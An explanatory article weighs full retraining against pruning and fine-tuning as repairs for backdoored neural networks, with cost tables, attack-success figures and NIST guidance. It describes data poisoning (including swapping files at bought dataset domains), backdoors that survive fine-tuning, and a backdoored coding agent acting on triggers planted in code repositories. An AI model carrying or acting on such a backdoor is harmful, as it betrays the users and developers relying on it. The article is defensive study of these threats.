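Retraining from scratch on clean data removes any backdoor in the old weights, including one designed to survive fine-tuning. The defender does not need to know the trigger or decide when the backdoor has gone. Whether full retraining is worth the expense depends on how much more it costs than partial retraining, how likely a backdoor is, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

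### What full retraining requires

To retrain a network from scratch, a defender needs computing power, time, the skill to run the training, and a complete set of clean data. Fine-tuning takes much the same skill but far less computing power, time and data. Pruning takes even less, as Liu and colleagues point out in *Fine-Pruning*, because it involves no training.

In 2017, Liu, Xie and Srivastava attributed the market for ready-trained networks to the time training takes. A ResNet, a common type of image classifier, needed a few weeks of training on the ImageNet photographs, even with one of the best graphics processors available.

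A customer who outsourced her model's training still has her own dataset, so she could buy more computing time and retrain from scratch. Someone who downloaded a large model may be unable to do this at any price, because they may not be able to get the training data. NIST notes that few developers of such models publish key details of their training data, and that usually no single organisation controls all of it. Many datasets are lists of labels and links to files on other people's servers. An attacker can buy some of the linked domains and replace the files, so even a defender who has the list may not get the original data.

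### When the dataset is poisoned

If the backdoor came from the dataset, retraining from scratch will put it back unless the defender first removes nearly all the poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned ones. The 500 that remain make up 1.1% of the cleaned dataset, and Min and colleagues found that a BadNets backdoor worked on every triggered image when half that share of the data was poisoned. NIST also says such filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data.

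Another approach is to split the dataset into separate parts, train one network on each, and combine their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example can then corrupt only one vote. If 250 networks vote 180 to 70 for "stop sign", an attacker would need at least 55 poisoned examples to change the result. This limit is mathematically guaranteed, but 500 poisoned images would far exceed it, and each network learns from only 200 of the 50,000 images.

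In *PAD-FT*, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) try to repair the network using the poisoned dataset. They measure the backdoored network's loss on every training image and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total, as probably clean. They then use these images to cap each neuron's output, since triggers often cause unusually strong activity, and to retrain only the last layer.

They compare this with DBD, a defence that trains a new network on the poisoned data. The network first learns features without the labels, so it cannot associate the trigger with the attacker's label at that stage. The table gives results at a 10% poisoning rate.

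| Dataset and attack | Attack success, no defence | After DBD | After PAD-FT | Clean accuracy (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.8% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 91.8%, 79.9%, 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.8% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 93.7%, 90.1%, 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 96.9% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 90.6%, 85.5%, 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 86.0% | 91.5% | 0.1% | 67.2%, 54.6%, 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 69.4%, 57.6%, 50.6% |
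| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 100% | 97.2% | 0.5% | 71.1%, 55.8%, 54.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the backdoor came back at almost full strength in the new network trained with DBD. PAD-FT removed most of each backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points, far more than the stronger forms of fine-tuning that start from a trusted clean dataset.

PAD-FT's results also depend on how many images the defender keeps. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, keeping 4,000 images instead of 2,500 raised attack success from 6.6% to 11.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.3% to 82.0%. Xu and colleagues think the larger selection included more poisoned images. This is plausible because a backdoored network also has a low loss on triggered images. If the attacker drew the 5,000 poisoned images evenly from all ten classes, they would make up more than half of the images labelled with the target class.

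### How much partial retraining saves

Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning AlexNet, the network design behind their speech recogniser, took less than an hour. Training it from scratch can take more than six days, at least 144 times as long.

The two figures are probably for different training tasks. The hour comes from the paper's own experiments and the six days from earlier work, presumably on ImageNet, for which AlexNet was designed. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images, while the speech recogniser's training set had 3,000 recordings. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, six days on ImageNet corresponds to about 20 minutes on 3,000 recordings with the same number of passes. A small dataset would probably need more passes, but the ratio of full to partial retraining time for the speech recogniser would still be much lower than 144 to 1.

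More recent run times show that defending a small network takes little computation. Karim and colleagues timed six defences on one consumer graphics card, averaging over 14 attacks. Their own method, Neural mask Fine-Tuning, took 28 seconds. FT-SAM took 99 seconds, partly because it computes the gradient twice in each step. The slowest defence, ANP, took 118 seconds.

Full training would not take very long on that card either. Karim and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through 50,000 images, whereas their defence makes 100 passes through 500. Full training therefore processes 200 times as many images, counting repeats, and would take about an hour and a half if each image took about as long as in the defence. A defender with the whole clean dataset would have little reason to risk partial retraining to save that much time. Clean data is the scarce resource for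 networks of this size, which are the ones most defences were tested on.

For large language models, the difference in computation is much greater. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so token counts give an approximate ratio. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly over more than 3.5 billion tokens, which is about one three-thousandth of 11 trillion. Someone repairing a model with 520 billion weights could therefore fine-tune it for a long time, or several times, with a small fraction of the computation needed to train a replacement.

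### A score for comparing defences

Liu and colleagues rank defences by what they call the defender's utility:

utility = clean accuracy − attack success rate

A perfect network would score 1. The speech recogniser scores 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 after fine-tuning, and 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 after pruning and then fine-tuning. The table also includes the version of each backdoor that uses the same neurons as clean inputs. Liu and colleagues report the speech scores, and the road sign scores are calculated from their figures for accuracy and attack success.

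| Network | Defence | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Road signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Road signs | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

For both networks, pruning before fine-tuning scores better than fine-tuning alone, whichever backdoor the attacker chooses. On faces the two defences score almost the same, because fine-tuning alone had already removed the backdoor. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker who expects fine-tuning does best with the ordinary backdoor. Their figures support this for road signs but not for speech, where the defender's score is lower against the backdoor with shared neurons (0.468) than against the ordinary one (0.555).

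The score is of limited use for deciding whether to retrain from scratch, because it leaves out the cost of each defence and assumes that the network has a backdoor. It also gives equal weight to a percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of attack success, although a successful attack may cost millions more than a misheard digit.

### A worked decision

An example with invented costs includes what the score leaves out. Fine-tuning costs $1,000, with or without pruning. Full retraining costs $144,000, which keeps the ratio from *Fine-Pruning*, and a successful attack costs $10 million. The attack success rates are those for the speech recogniser: 77% with no defence, 43.5% after fine-tuning and 2% after pruning and fine-tuning. Full retraining uses clean data and leaves no backdoor. If there is a backdoor, the attacker tries it once. The expected cost of each option is then

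cost of the defence + p × s × $10 million

where p is the chance that the supplied network has a backdoor and s is the attack success rate after the defence.

| Option | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $77,000 | $385,000 | $5,775,000 |
| Fine-tune | $44,500 | $218,500 | $3,263,500 |
| Prune, then fine-tune | $3,000 | $11,000 | $151,000 |
| Retrain from scratch | $144,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 |

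Fine-tuning and full retraining cost the same when 1,000 + 4,350,000p = 144,000, or when p is about 3.3%. Above that, full retraining is cheaper. Pruning and fine-tuning together cost less than full retraining until p reaches 71.5%.

That second threshold depends almost entirely on the 2% figure, which comes from one speech recogniser. The same defence left attack success at 28.8% for road signs. With that figure and a p of 5%, the expected cost of pruning and fine-tuning is $145,000, slightly more than full retraining. When Veldanda and Garg trained the face network again, the defence left attack success at 96%, which would raise the expected cost to about $481,000. The defender cannot tell which case applies. If she thought all three equally likely, she would have to plan for the average, about 42%, which is hardly better than fine-tuning alone achieved on the speech recogniser.

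The example also favours full retraining because it assumes clean data. If a backdoor came from the dataset, full retraining would reproduce it with its original 77% success rate. If there is a 50% chance that any backdoor came from the dataset, the expected cost of full retraining at a p of 5% rises to $336,500, compared with $218,500 for fine-tuning. If that chance is above 56%, full retraining has a higher expected cost than fine-tuning at any value of p.

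Lost accuracy also costs the defender money, whether or not the network had a backdoor. If the network handles a million inputs a year and each error costs $5, losing 0.2 percentage points of accuracy costs $10,000 a year, and losing two points costs $100,000. A strong form of fine-tuning could therefore cost more in ordinary errors than in computing time.

### Attackers who try again

The calculation gave the attacker one attempt. If he can make n attempts, each with an independent chance s of working, the chance that at least one works is

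1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Attack success rate per attempt | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 43.5% | 43.5% | 94% | 99.7% |

A defence that cuts attack success from 77% to 43.5% provides very little protection against an attacker who can try five times. If one success is enough to cause the full $10 million of damage, five attempts lower the point at which full retraining becomes cheaper than fine-tuning from 3.3% to 1.5%. For pruning and fine-tuning together, the threshold falls from 71.5% to about 15%.

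Attempts are often not independent. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same file, so an attacker who resubmits a picture that failed will fail again. Different inputs can also share whatever makes the trigger work or fail. Suppose a trigger works on 87% of recordings from half of all speakers and never works for the other half. The average success rate is 43.5%, which the formula converts to a 94% chance of succeeding within five attempts, but an attacker who can use only his own voice has about a 50% chance. In general, the formula overstates the risk if the trigger works more often for some attackers or in some settings than others, and each attacker stays in the same setting.

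An attacker who changes his approach after each failure can do better than the formula suggests. If he has recordings of several speakers, he could switch to a new voice whenever one fails and soon find one that works.

Language-model agents give an attacker many attempts without any effort, because an agent may take dozens of steps with the trigger in view. At the 20% success rate that Zhan and colleagues measured for one fine-tuned coding agent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent steps would be 89%. But the same agent's rate was only 2% when the trigger came at the first possible point. Success evidently depends on the situation, so ten steps of one task are unlikely to be independent. A trigger in a public code repository can reach many agents doing unrelated work, and their results should be closer to independent.

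The defender can limit the number of attempts. If a voice-controlled lock shuts down after three failures, the attacker's chance is 6% at a 2% success rate and 82% at 43.5%. Monitoring has a similar effect. If every failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, and he otherwise keeps trying, his overall chance of success is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d)

When d is 50%, the result is about 4% for an s of 2% and about 61% for an s of 43.5%. Monitoring is therefore a useful addition to a defence that removes most of the backdoor, but it cannot make up for a weak one.

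### Alternatives to retraining

The simplest way to avoid these costs is to start with a network from a trusted source, which is unlikely to have a backdoor. A defender can also check a downloaded file against its *cryptographic hash*, a short code that the publisher computes from the original file. An altered file would produce a different code. NIST recommends this check for training data downloaded from the web. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since its publication, so the check doesn't protect against a publisher who is dishonest or who unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

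Running a backdoor detector before using a network lets the defender reserve full retraining for networks that seem to need it. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. If the probability of a backdoor, p, is 5% before the check, it rises to about 49% for a flagged network and falls to about 0.6% for one that passes. In the worked example, fully retraining only the flagged networks and fine-tuning the rest has an expected cost of about $36,000, compared with $218,500 for fine-tuning every network and $144,000 for retraining every one from scratch.

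According to NIST, a detection method called meta neural analysis requires the defender to train thousands of "shadow" networks for comparison. That makes sense for an organisation that checks many networks of the same type, but probably not for someone with a single network that she could simply train again.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava also tested two input filters on the digit classifiers they had retrained. The detector for unusual inputs caught 99.8% of the triggered images, while retraining stopped 94.1% from working, but the detector also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. The network that reconstructs each image stopped 90.2% of the triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. It needs no access to the classifier's weights, so it would also suit a customer who cannot retrain.

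The detector's false alarms would be expensive in regular use. If one input in 10,000 has the trigger, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 triggered inputs in a million, but it would also reject about 122,000 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. At ten cents per alarm, checking them would cost about $12,000 for every million inputs, whereas the defender in the example pays $1,000 once for fine-tuning.

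### Official guidance on repair

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists retraining, along with pruning and fine-tuning, as a way to repair a network after a defender has detected a backdoor. It does not rank the three methods or specify how much retraining is enough, and it deliberately does not cover how organisations should make decisions about these risks.

The taxonomy also gives reasons why a repair might fail. Some "latent" backdoors are designed to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers, and some backdoors in pretrained generative models persist through users' fine-tuning or additional safety training. According to the taxonomy, most published defences were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and protection against poisoned models from suppliers is a critical open problem.

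For generative models, NIST therefore suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm from malicious outputs. For example, a developer might keep passwords away from a coding agent or require a person to approve its uploads. In the worked example, these measures reduce the $10 million loss, not the chance of an attack. If an attacker could do at most $100,000 of damage, fine-tuning would be cheaper than full retraining even for a network that certainly had a backdoor, at $44,500 against $144,000 for a single attempt.
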